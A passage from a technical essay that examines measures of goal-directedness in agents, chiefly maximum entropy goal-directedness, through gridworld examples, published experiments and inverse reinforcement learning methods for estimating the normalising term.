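Because M screens off T from the agent's decisions, P(t | m) is the same under every policy. Each policy therefore has the same average reward under R_M as under R_T, so the two rewards give the same candidate predictions. This means that rewards on M give every prediction that rewards on T give, and may also give others.

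The two scores differ in the four-door example. Let the target be whether the mouse goes to bed fed, which depends only on whether it found cheese of either kind. The cheddar mouse scores 0.69 for being fed and 1.39 for which cheese it found.

The theorem can fail without this condition. Suppose that each morning either a bridge or a tunnel is closed, with equal probability, and a driver who listens to the radio always takes the open one. The driver scores 0.69 for arriving on time but 0 for the choice of road alone, because they take each road half the time. The road doesn't screen off the arrival, because the closure affects both what the driver decides and which road is open. Drivers who take the bridge always arrive on time if they listen to the radio, but only half the time if they don't. If the observer counts the closure as an intermediate variable too, the score for the intermediates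 rises to 0.69 and the theorem applies.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow, so an observer need not look arbitrarily far ahead. This requires "tomorrow" to include everything through which the agent's decisions affect next week, so the class of rewards is very large. The same argument applies to every moment before tomorrow. An action usually affects the later future only through the state right after it, and rewards over that state can come close to rewards over the action itself. Choosing a nearer target therefore spares the observer long-range forecasts, but it can bring back the trivial fit.

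The theorem also means that we can't tell from a high score whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a step towards something else. The difference can matter a great deal in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies what happens in the reverse case, when an AI system confuses a person's instrumental goals with their terminal ones.

### Charging for complexity

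An observer can allow every reward and penalize complicated ones, instead of forbidding some rewards. MacDermott and colleagues mention this alternative but don't pursue it.

A common way to set the penalty on a reward is by *description length*. If ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down the reward in some programming language, the reward gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each bit adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the penalty. On the 40-cell grid, a reward for doing exactly what a deterministic agent does has to specify one of four actions for each cell. That takes 80 bits, which is a penalty of 55 nats. But a perfect forecast of a single 50-step run gains 69 nats, which already exceeds the penalty. The penalty stays fixed as the evidence grows, so it does little to prevent tailored rewards from scoring well when the record is long.

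It does even less to prevent simple habits from scoring highly. "Roll left" is a very short description, so the clockwork toy would still get a high score. Orseau and colleagues deal with this in their comparison of agents with devices by penalizing both the goal and the direct rule for length. The toy's rule is at least as short as any goal that explains its behavior, so explaining the toy by a goal has no advantage.

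The proposal by Orseau and colleagues limits how strong the evidence for agency can be, because a program that contains a planner and a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs and so also counts as a device. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description, and the evidence for agency can't exceed that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the goal's length, which changes the weight of a goal of length ℓ from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ).

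The paper's experiments allowed only four goals, one for each coloured balloon in a gridworld, and gave them equal weight. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the total surprise was 18.0 nats under the device description and 37.5 nats under the goals. The four goals did not include a reward for running in circles, so the comparison did not test that explanation.

Xu and Rivera discuss a more general definition by Kosoy, which weights each reward by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. They note that the calculation requires maximizing over all utility functions and all universal computers. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. For example, running in circles would be a simple goal in a language that had a one-word command for it.

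Preferring simple explanations is also not enough when the observer has to learn both the agent's goal and how it chooses actions. Skalse and Abate describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner that prefers the simplest combination of goal and decision method will always have degenerate solutions available. MEG avoids this problem because it fixes how goals lead to actions by always forecasting soft-optimal behavior.

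Xu and Rivera use *sparsity* as their own measure of simplicity. A sparse reward is zero, or nearly so, for most states or transitions, so there is little to specify. They generate sparse rewards by picking a random number of transitions, giving each a random reward and leaving the others at zero. They expect the resulting policies to be far-sighted, because an agent that rarely receives a reward has to plan ahead to get one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses sparsity, but to choose one reward from all those that fit a policy perfectly.

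The foxes compare differently under sparsity, which counts the nonzero rewards needed to explain a behaviour. Suppose the only reward is for crossing from left to right. The best plan is then to cross, go back and cross again, so a single nonzero reward explains the pacing fox. A single reward also explains the fox that always chooses the left end, but the fox that stays wherever it starts needs two. The pacing fox scored 0 when the rewards were for positions, but now it looks like an agent that walks back to the left so that it can earn the reward again. However, the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world, since cutting one square of a grid into ten turns one reward into ten.

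Excluding actions is the easiest remedy to apply, since it requires no programming language and no weights. It is also the crudest, because it would miss goals that consist of actions, such as a dancer's goal of performing a sequence of movements.

All of these remedies bring the environment model back, because the observer again has to plan for each candidate reward.

### Missing cheese and a second mouse

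Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to MEG, some of which can be answered mathematically. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is optimal for getting cheese there, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that, under MEG, an agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MEG gives the opposite result, because every policy scores 0 when no policy affects the reward. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so strictly speaking all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The score is an amount of evidence, and in this case there is none. Their point would be a problem if the score were a fraction of the maximum, because the fraction would be 0/0. A mouse that methodically searches the empty grid seems to want something, and a reward for inspecting new squares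 could give it a high score.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the MEG score might depend on how one draws the causal diagram, since the mouse's choice does lead to the black hole. However, the proof that the score is 0 requires only that all policies earn the same average reward, so an extra arrow in the diagram doesn't change the score. If one route is faster and the reward depends on the time of arrival, the mouse's choice affects the reward and the score can be positive.

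Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. They ask how to distinguish an agent directed towards one set of conditions, such as getting cheese, from one directed towards the same conditions plus another, such as getting it right now. Part of the answer is that a finer class of rewards contains the coarser one, so the score can't fall when the observer adds detail, and the size of any rise shows how much the detail helps. The detail helped for the mouse that always chose cheddar but not for the one that took either cheese.

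But the comparison can distinguish two goals only in an environment where they predict different behaviour. If there is only one piece of cheese, wanting cheese and wanting that piece predict the same behaviour. A more detailed goal can also score higher even when it isn't the goal the agent was trained on. In MacDermott and colleagues' gridworld, an agent trained to reach any of several goal squares appeared more strongly directed towards the nearest ones. There is also no natural limit to how much detail to add, since a goal with enough detail becomes a description of the behaviour.

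Another objection is that MEG's definition doesn't allow loops in the causal diagram, which can arise when there are several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice that move at the same moment, each taking account of what the other decides. Methods from game theory can handle some such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The observer can still score one mouse without solving the game. If each mouse can respond only to what the other did at earlier steps, the loop disappears, and the second mouse's actual policy becomes part of the first mouse's environment. Suppose a corridor has cheese at both ends, and two mice that pick the same end must share. The first mouse always goes left. If the second always goes right, the first scores 0.69 for the amount of cheese it gets. If the second chooses by tossing a coin, the first scores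 0, because both ends give it the same amount of cheese on average.

This treatment fails when the second mouse learns the first one's habits and adjusts to them. The second mouse would then behave differently if the first followed another policy, so the observer can't hold the dynamics fixed while comparing policies. The objection still applies to trading programs, negotiators and other systems that adapt to each other.

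Rajcic and Søgaard don't think such measures are fundamentally misguided. They want researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard definition that says an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of four choices a *reference frame*. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

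Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. If we say its goal is to set the room to 20°, we could equally say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. The thermostat's MEG score depends on which rewards we consider. Suppose it can choose 18°, 20° or 22°, and people turn the dial to each equally often. For a reward that depends only on its own setting, the broken thermostat scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum. For a reward based on matching the dial, it scores 0, because it matches a third of the time, as often as a thermostat choosing at random. A working thermostat scores 0 for the first reward and ln 3 for the second.

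Someone who wants to know whether the heating responds to the dial has a good reason to prefer the second reward, so it seems too strong to call the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues do.

They suggest choosing among frames by their predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. That principle can't settle the choice of reward class alone. Adding rewards never lowers the score, so the frame with the most predictive power is always the one that allows rewards for the actions themselves. Under that frame, both thermostats, the rock and the clockwork toy get the highest possible score for goal-directedness.

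## What have the small-scale experiments shown?

The choice of reward class also makes a large difference in practice. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a policy in CliffWorld, a gridworld small enough for exact planning. The policy scored 2.4 nats for the reward that defined its task and 26.1 nats for the best reward that a neural network could find.

### A windy cliff

CliffWorld is a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. On 30% of steps, wind blows the agent one square further up than intended, towards the cliff. The agent earns 10 points for each step on the goal, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. Its best strategy is therefore to go around below the cliff and then stay at the goal.

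MacDermott and colleagues computed known-reward MEG for the environment's own reward. For unknown-reward MEG, they searched the rewards that a network with one hidden layer of 256 units can compute from the state, and averaged the results of several runs.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal from the corner along the top row and down the last column. They then scored an optimal policy for each version:

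| Length of goal region (squares) | Known-reward MEG | Unknown-reward MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-reward score mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. For example, when only the top-right corner counts as the goal, an agent there stays on it by pushing up or right against the walls and leaves it by moving left or down. When the goal is two squares long in each direction, all four moves from the corner end on a goal square, so the reward hardly helps predict which move the agent will make.

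MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as decreasing as tasks get easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grows from three squares to four. The increase need not be an error. A larger goal adds ways to succeed, but it can also reduce the number of optimal routes. Suppose two routes to the corner are equally fast, but only one reaches the enlarged goal sooner. The other is then no longer optimal, so the reward predicts the agent's path more precisely than before.

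The unknown-reward score stays high throughout. Maps of where the agent spends its time show that it consistently heads for the same part of the enlarged goal, the squares nearest to it. A reward for only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the reward that defined the task.

An observer who trusted the best-fitting reward would be only partly right to conclude that the agent wants to be on those particular squares. Getting to the nearest goal square quickly is part of the task, since each step of delay loses the agent 11 points, but staying there afterwards is not, because every goal square gives the same reward. If the agent stays, that may only reflect how the planning program chooses between equally good moves, yet the score treats staying as evidence of a goal.

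The differences among the unknown-reward scores are too small to interpret. The lowest and highest scores are 3.3 nats apart, but the incomplete search discussed earlier apparently made the first row's score at least 3.5 nats too low, and the size of the error may differ in the other rows.

MacDermott and colleagues don't give the number of steps in a run, T, so we can't express these scores as fractions of the maximum, T ln 4. Each step can contribute at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 steps. We also can't infer T from imitation, the software library they adapted. The example in its *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* uses 8 steps on a narrower cliff, and a tutorial for the library uses 40.

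### One wrong move in ten

In their other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues degraded an optimal policy by making it *ε-greedy*. An ε-greedy policy usually takes the best action, but with probability ε it takes a random one, however much reward that loses.

| ε | Known-reward MEG | Unknown-reward MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
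| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The 2.4 in the first row is surprisingly low. With a single goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so slipping on one move in ten seems to remove most of the evidence that the agent is pursuing that reward.

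MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the size of this drop, but a likely cause is the way MEG models mistakes. A soft-optimal agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose a little. For example, stepping left from the goal puts the agent on the cliff and loses it 20 points. At β = 1, the soft-optimal forecast gives that step a probability of about one in a billion, but an ε-greedy agent takes it every few dozen steps. To allow for such slips, the observer has to use a much lower β, which also greatly reduces the probability the forecast gives to good moves.

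Even so, 2.4 looks too low. Known-reward MEG is the least randomness an agent must give up to earn its average reward. If the walls just stop the agent, one that slips on a tenth of its moves will still be on the goal about 94% of the time after it arrives. By a rough calculation, earning that much at the goal requires giving up about 0.4 nats per step. Even the shortest possible run, 28 steps, leaves about 15 steps at the goal, so the score should be around 6 without counting the journey there. The score may be too low because the search for β stopped before it reached the peak. Until someone repeats the calculation, it is safer to rely on the direction of the known-reward results than on their size.

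The unknown-reward search did much better, with 26.1 nats for the same policy. It could choose a reward that makes the cliff only slightly worse than other squares, so that slips onto it no longer count as severe mistakes and β can stay high. If so, the observer would correctly infer that the agent is heading for the goal but would underestimate how bad the cliff is for its task.

The bottom rows suggest that a slipping agent in this experiment picks only from the three actions other than the best one, which makes it fully random at ε = 0.75. Under the usual definition, it picks from all four and is fully random only at ε = 1. The unknown-reward score falls tenfold between ε = 0.6 and 0.7. Over that interval, the gain from a perfect forecast would fall from 0.054 to 0.006 nats per step if slips exclude the best action, but from 0.204 to 0.118 under the usual definition. Excluding the best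 action therefore fits much better. It also explains why the known-reward score rises again at ε = 0.9. The agent then picks the best action less often than chance, and because the measure is unsigned, doing worse than chance also raises the score.

### Balloons and reflexes

Orseau and colleagues build random slips into the forecast itself. In their model, an agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. This model would suit the clumsy policies in CliffWorld well. In states with a single best action, it could gain 0.95 nats per step when predicting the policy with ε = 0.1. It would do worse than soft-optimality on an agent that is careless in open ground but careful near the edge.

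The experiments use a gridworld with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter moves a triangle around the grid, and the program compares two explanations of its path. Under the first, the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons. Under the second, it is a device that reacts to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, which makes 24 situations. A deterministic device takes one of 4 actions in each situation, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, such devices.

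The program learns the device's reactions as it goes. In a new situation, it gives each action a probability of 1/4. If the triangle made the same move the last three times it was in a situation, the program gives that move a probability of 4/7.

The comparison uses *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation gave to the whole path. Lower is better:

| Behaviour | Surprise as a device (nats) | Surprise as an agent (nats) |
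|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Going straight to the balloon favours the agent explanation by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1 if both explanations were equally likely beforehand. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon favours it even more, by 11.5 nats, although nearly half of the steps were unnecessary. This is because a longer path contains more evidence and the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

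Circling favours the device by about 19.5 nats. Attributing one of the four goals predicted the 25 steps worse than uniform guessing, which would have had a surprise of 34.7 nats. This can't happen with MEG, because its observer picks the best β after seeing the data. Orseau and colleagues average over ε instead, so their surprise includes a penalty for not knowing ε in advance.

The program compares only two explanations and has no option for "neither", so when the triangle moves randomly, it still assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device. Guessing would have had a surprise of 138.6, less than either explanation. MEG gives random behaviour a score of 0, which is easier to interpret.

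The most informative case is a triangle that heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. If the goal is fixed, the agent explanation has a surprise of 92.1 and the device explanation 64.5, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the surprise of the agent explanation drops to 30.3, and the triangle looks overwhelmingly like an agent.

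The two calculations used the same path and differed only in that the second didn't assume the agent keeps the same goal. This assumption matters for MEG too, because the CliffWorld experiments use a single reward to explain an entire run. An agent that often changes goals could get a low score even if it pursued each one efficiently.

### A classifier in place of a search

Xu and Rivera generate many policies in advance and train a classifier to recognise how each was made, so they don't have to search for a reward each time they score a policy. *Random* policies have an arbitrary action in every state. To make *dense-reward* policies, they give every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and then find a near-optimal policy. For *sparse-reward* policies, they reward only some states or transitions.

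To compare dense-reward policies with random ones, they show the classifier equal numbers of both. If it thinks a new policy has probability p of being a dense-reward policy, the goal-directedness score is

G = p / (1 − p)

A policy that the classifier rates as equally likely to come from either method has p = 0.5 and G = 1, while p = 0.9 gives G = 9. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's G is the probability of getting a policy by the dense-reward method divided by the probability of getting it at random.

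MEG depends on how well the single best reward function predicts the policy, while G depends on how large a share of all reward functions would lead to that policy. A policy that is perfect for one unusual goal and poor for every other could therefore have a high MEG and a low G.

The first tests used 10,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action was deterministic, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera computed an optimal policy for half of the problems and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature for telling the optimal policies from the random ones was how often the agent stayed in the same state. The next most useful was how many other states the agent could reach in one step from the states it visited.

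This makes sense because a random policy often stays in a worthless state, while an optimal one moves on until it finds a better one. Xu and Rivera connect this behavior with Turner and colleagues' earlier finding, in work on power-seeking, that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But the classifier can therefore do well by learning a simple symptom of planning. Adding further clues improved its accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. Neither could reliably distinguish sparse-reward from dense-reward policies.

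When Xu and Rivera also made the outcomes of actions random, the measure had almost nothing to detect. They drew 10,000 rewards and found the optimal policy for each, and no policy came up more than three times. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million possible policies, so this is roughly what one would get by choosing policies uniformly at random. The true G would then be close to 1 for almost every policy, even one that was exactly optimal for some reward. A likely reason is that rewards on transitions can favour any action in any state, so no policy has much of an advantage, which is a statistical form of the problem of tailored rewards.

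### The taxi that drove backwards

Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard practice problem with 500 states and 6 actions in which a cab collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 policies on dense rewards and 50 on sparse rewards that covered only 1% of the states, each by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. Then they trained a group of classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

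With enough training, the classifiers did this well, with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Xu and Rivera then tested them on policies made in other ways, to see whether they had learned to recognise goal-directedness or only something correlated with it.

The results were discouraging. In one test, researchers altered policies trained to do the real taxi job. In about half of the states where the cab stayed still, they replaced the action with one that moved it. This should have made the policies less coherent, but classifiers that compared dense-reward with random policies rated them as more goal-directed.

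In another test, they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the cab got stuck in loops, and the ratings stayed about the same. They then swapped every action with its neighbour in the list, which in Taxi exchanges north with south and east with west, and the ratings still didn't change. The classifiers seem to have relied mostly on how often the cab stayed put, which the swap didn't change.

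Xu and Rivera report these failures and call the tests of generalisation inconclusive. They also point out that, outside toy examples, researchers have no agreed list of goal-directed and undirected policies against which to check any measure.

Exact planning should be feasible in Taxi, although they considered it intractable and used a classifier instead. A full transition table for 500 states and 6 actions has 1.5 million entries, and a laptop can go through it hundreds of times in seconds or minutes. Someone could compute known-reward MEG for the same policies, including the ones with swapped actions, and compare the two measures directly.

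Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. They trained some copies on every token of the solutions to school mathematics problems, and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ranked them by how sparse their training signal was, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It also labelled a model trained with a common method of learning from human preferences as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

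This is weak evidence about goals. A model that learns from one token in each text gets less feedback than a model that learns from all of them, but the two don't necessarily have different goals. Xu and Rivera caution that the classifier may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning process.

### Perfect maps

All of these gridworld experiments gave the observer an accurate model of the environment. For CliffWorld, the method in the imitation library uses a complete table of transition probabilities, including the strength of the wind. MacDermott and colleagues also had the policy itself, so they didn't have to estimate it from a limited number of runs.

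Orseau and colleagues gave their program only one path, of 25 to 100 steps where they report the length, which is closer to what an observer of a real system would have. But they also gave it the map, the positions of all four balloons, and the information that any goal must be one of the balloons. Their general theory allows for an agent that is unsure about its environment and learns as it goes, but the experiments don't use this feature.

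Xu and Rivera ran a million episodes to generate their 100 training policies for Taxi, all in an environment they could restart at will. Applying the trained classifier to another Taxi policy takes little compute. A different environment would require generating new policies and training the classifier again, unless the original training had covered many environments, as it did with the 10-state problems.

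None of these experiments tests how much a measure degrades when the observer assumes the wrong dynamics. CliffWorld would be convenient for testing this. An observer could assume that the wind blows 20% of the time instead of 30%, recalculate the scores, and check whether the same reward still fits best.

### After CliffWorld

Nobody appears to have published a larger application of MEG in 2025 or 2026. Two studies measure goal-directedness in language models in other ways. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how fully a model uses its capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites MEG, but its grid experiments report how often the agent's actions are optimal, how random they are, and how far they diverge from an optimal policy. These measures take the goal as given, so they require no search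 over rewards.

MacDermott and colleagues had planned to apply MEG inside neural networks, using rewards that depend on a network's hidden states. This might reveal goals about things the network represents but nobody thought to measure in its environment. It would require a much larger search than CliffWorld did, and also some protection against trivial explanations, because a network's hidden states largely determine its next action.

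## Can the score be estimated when the dynamics are unknown?

An observer who does not know the dynamics can get every part of the score from recorded runs except the soft value V_1, which depends on the reward other policies would get. The observer may be able to find this out by acting in the environment, may have records of many different agents acting in it, or may have records of only the agent to be scored.

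### Sampling the normalising term

When every action has a certain outcome, the soft value is the logarithm of a sum over all possible runs:

V_1 = ln Z, where Z = Σ_τ exp(β R(τ))

R(τ) is the total reward of run τ. Dividing each exp(β R(τ)) by Z, the *normalising term* or partition function, makes the forecast's probabilities add up to 1. At the junction with β = 1, one run reaches G and three don't, so Z = e + 3 ≈ 5.72.

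Nobody can list every run of a robot arm, but an observer who can operate the arm can estimate Z by *importance sampling*. The observer runs some policy q and gives each run the weight exp(β R(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that run. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for q producing some runs more often than others, so the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. If the observer tosses a coin at each choice in the junction, the run to G has a weight of 10.87 and the others have a weight of 4. If three of ten runs reach G, the estimate of Z is 6.06, which gives a V_1 of 1.80, while the correct value is 1.74.

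Estimating V_1 from random runs works badly when success is rare. In the maze with ten successive choices and one route to a prize worth 1, the true V_1 at β = 10 is 10.05, and an agent that always gets the prize scores 6.89. An observer who makes 100 random runs has a 91% chance of never finding the prize. The observer would then estimate V_1 as 6.93 and the agent's score as 10, which is above the maximum possible score.

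Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve the sampling policy as they go. They start from a random controller or an imitation of the demonstrations, and repeat these steps (they write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards):

1. Run the sampling policy on the robot and add the new runs to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward, a neural network, to make the demonstrations more probable, using the whole pool to estimate Z.
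3. Improve the sampling policy a little for the new reward.

The ideal sampling policy is the soft-optimal policy, which produces each run with probability exp(β R(τ)) / Z. Every weight then equals Z, so a single run would be enough to estimate Z. Because the third step trains the sampling policy toward this ideal, it is planning by trial and error. But the sampling policy doesn't have to be fully trained before each change of reward, because the weights correct for its difference from the ideal. Finn and colleagues used the method with human demonstrations to teach a real robot to place a dish in a rack.

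They also found that with small samples they had to add the demonstrations to the pool. Otherwise the method could make the demonstrations look better and better without limit, and often did. In the maze, if the observer pools 100 failed random runs with 100 of the agent's own runs and computes the weights for the mixture, the estimated V_1 is 10.04, which is almost exactly right. But adding the agent's runs only covers the agent's own route. If there is a second route to the prize that nobody has taken, the true score at β = 10 is 6.22, while the estimate is still 6.89.

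Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning as "dynamics-free", meaning that it doesn't require a known model of the world. It still requires interaction with the world, since the sampling policy acts on the physical robot in every round. Finn and colleagues even fit simple local models of the dynamics to the resulting runs.

The method also assumes that outcomes are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the average weight tends towards the trajectory version of the soft value. That version gives careful agents too low a score, as with the risky shortcut.

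Guided cost learning would need further work before it could measure goal-directedness, because learning a reward requires only the relative sizes of the weights, whereas a score requires Z itself. If the observer overstates every q(τ) tenfold, the learned reward is unaffected but the score rises by 2.3 nats. Even when q is right, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average, which makes the score too high, though the error shrinks as the pool grows. MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG only for variables with finitely many values, but a robot's torque can take any value in a range. One could divide the range into bins, but a perfectly repeatable controller would then score higher the finer the bins.

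However, the observer can reuse the pool, because changing β or the candidate reward changes the weights but not the runs. The observer can therefore compare many candidate rewards before collecting more runs from the robot, as long as the pool contains runs that do well under each one.

### A policy against a discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating Z. Their method (AIRL) trains a policy π to imitate the agent and a *discriminator* to tell the two apart. Shown an action, the discriminator gives the probability that it came from the agent:

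D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Only f is learned here, because the observer already knows π.

In each round, the policy acts in the environment and the discriminator learns to distinguish its actions from the agent's. The policy then trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which is high for actions that the discriminator classifies as the agent's. This reward simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). The average of −ln π(a | s) over the policy's actions is its entropy, so the policy is learning to be soft-optimal for f. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every action, and f must equal the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities.

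That is the reward that fits anything. Fu and colleagues report that in several experiments it just encouraged copying the agent, and the copy failed once they changed the environment. Their remedy is to give f a particular form:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward over states, γ is the discount factor and h is a second learned function. With no discounting, summing f over a run cancels the intermediate values of h, leaving the total reward plus h at the end minus h at the start. This is the log-probability identity again, with h as the soft value. So along with the reward, AIRL learns the quantity needed to compute the score.

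However, reading the score directly from f would be risky. Until training has converged, the values of exp(f) for the actions in a state needn't add up to 1, so f isn't the logarithm of a probability. Gleave and Toyer point out that nothing guarantees convergence. They also show that when outcomes are random, there may be no function of s and s′ that fits. On a slippery floor, for example, stepping left and stepping right can both end on the left square, and f would then have to give both actions the same value, even if one of them was a mistake.

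A sounder procedure would use AIRL only to propose a reward. The observer would fix g, train a new soft-optimal policy for it at several values of β, and measure how well each policy predicts runs not used in the fitting. This requires the planning that AIRL tries to reduce, but only for the final candidates.

Estimating a score with AIRL requires less, in one respect, than inferring the reward. To recover the true reward up to a constant, Gleave and Toyer need deterministic dynamics that also satisfy a condition called decomposability. This condition fails on an ordinary grid where every action moves to a neighbouring square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move leads to the other colour, so no state offers a choice between the two. Adding an action that stays put fixes this. The failure doesn't affect MEG, because rewards that give the same forecast get the same score.

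Runs that end early are harder to handle, because adding a constant to the reward can then change the score. Gleave and Toyer cite the finding that a simulated one-legged robot can learn to hop passably from a constant positive reward that stops when the robot falls. Such a reward favors staying upright, whereas in runs of fixed length a constant reward doesn't help predict behavior and scores 0. Gleave and Toyer recommend environments with a fixed number of steps for comparing IRL algorithms, and the same advice holds for computing MEG.

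### Exploring before the agent arrives

An observer with free access to the environment could also do the planning in advance. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train a system that explores without demonstrations or rewards. It picks states as goals and learns one policy that can pursue any of them. Later, when shown a single run by another agent, it infers which goal that agent was pursuing.

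They prove that an earlier method of this kind systematically misidentifies goals because it ignores the normalising term, Z. In the junction, for example, a run from A through B to G earns 1 whether the goal is B or G, so comparing rewards alone gives a tie. But half of all possible runs pass B and only a quarter reach G, so Z is larger for B. At β = 5, the run is almost twice as probable if the goal is G as if it is B.

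Wantlin and colleagues use runs with known goals to train a network that infers a run's goal without computing Z. The network ranks goals against one another, so its output doesn't show whether even the best goal predicts the actions better than uniform guessing. The all-purpose policy is more promising for that because it gives probabilities for the observed actions, given the inferred goal. Comparing these with uniform guessing would give an approximate score without any new planning. This method would require versions of the policy for different values of β, and the only candidate goals would be single states.

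### A model from other agents' records

Now suppose that the observer can't act in the environment but has records of many agents there. The natural approach is to learn a model of the dynamics and plan in it. On a small grid this is a matter of counting:

estimated P(s′ | s, a) = (times that a in s led to s′) / (times that anyone took a in s)

The observer then runs the soft value recursion with the estimated probabilities. A left turn by another agent is as informative about the dynamics as one by the agent being scored, provided the dynamics don't depend on who is acting. Records of three agents at the junction are enough to fill in the whole maze if one goes right and up, another goes right and down, and the third goes left and then acts at random.

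The records must include every pair of a state and an action that some policy could reach, but not every possible run. A grid of 40 cells with 4 actions has about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 actions but only 160 pairs of a cell and an action, and the recursion can combine pairs that no single agent ever put together. If an action occurs in one run out of a hundred, the observer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and many more to estimate its outcomes.

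Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the soft values directly, without the table of probabilities. They use the next state in each record in place of an average over next states. Kang explains in his lecture notes that using one sampled next state gives the right value on average but inflates the squared error. If the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 1, but its squared error averages 1 instead of 0. Fitting to the raw squared errors would therefore favour values that vary too little, so the method includes a correction.

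The method benefits considerably from assuming that the agent is soft-optimal for some reward. For such an agent, V(s) = Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s) for every action, so how often it takes each action shows how much it values that action relative to the others. MEG can't use this equation to find V_1, because soft-optimality is the hypothesis under test.

Economists have long worked only with records of people's choices, since they can't rerun people's careers. In their version of the model, people always choose the best option, but each option carries a random private bonus that the researcher doesn't see. Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for the bonuses, people make each choice with the same probability as a soft-optimal policy would. An observer therefore can't use more records to tell whether an agent's lapses are mistakes or reflect tastes that went unrecorded.

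### The turn nobody took

With records of only the agent being scored, the observer may never see some actions at all. Suppose an agent at the junction always goes right, then goes up nine times out of ten and down otherwise. A long record shows what right, up and down do. It doesn't contain a single left turn, so the observer has to assume something about where "left" leads:

| Assumed result of going left | MEG for the reward at G |
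|---|---|
| A square where neither action reaches G | 0.95 |
| A square where one action reaches G | 0.37 |
| A square where both actions reach G | 0.07 |

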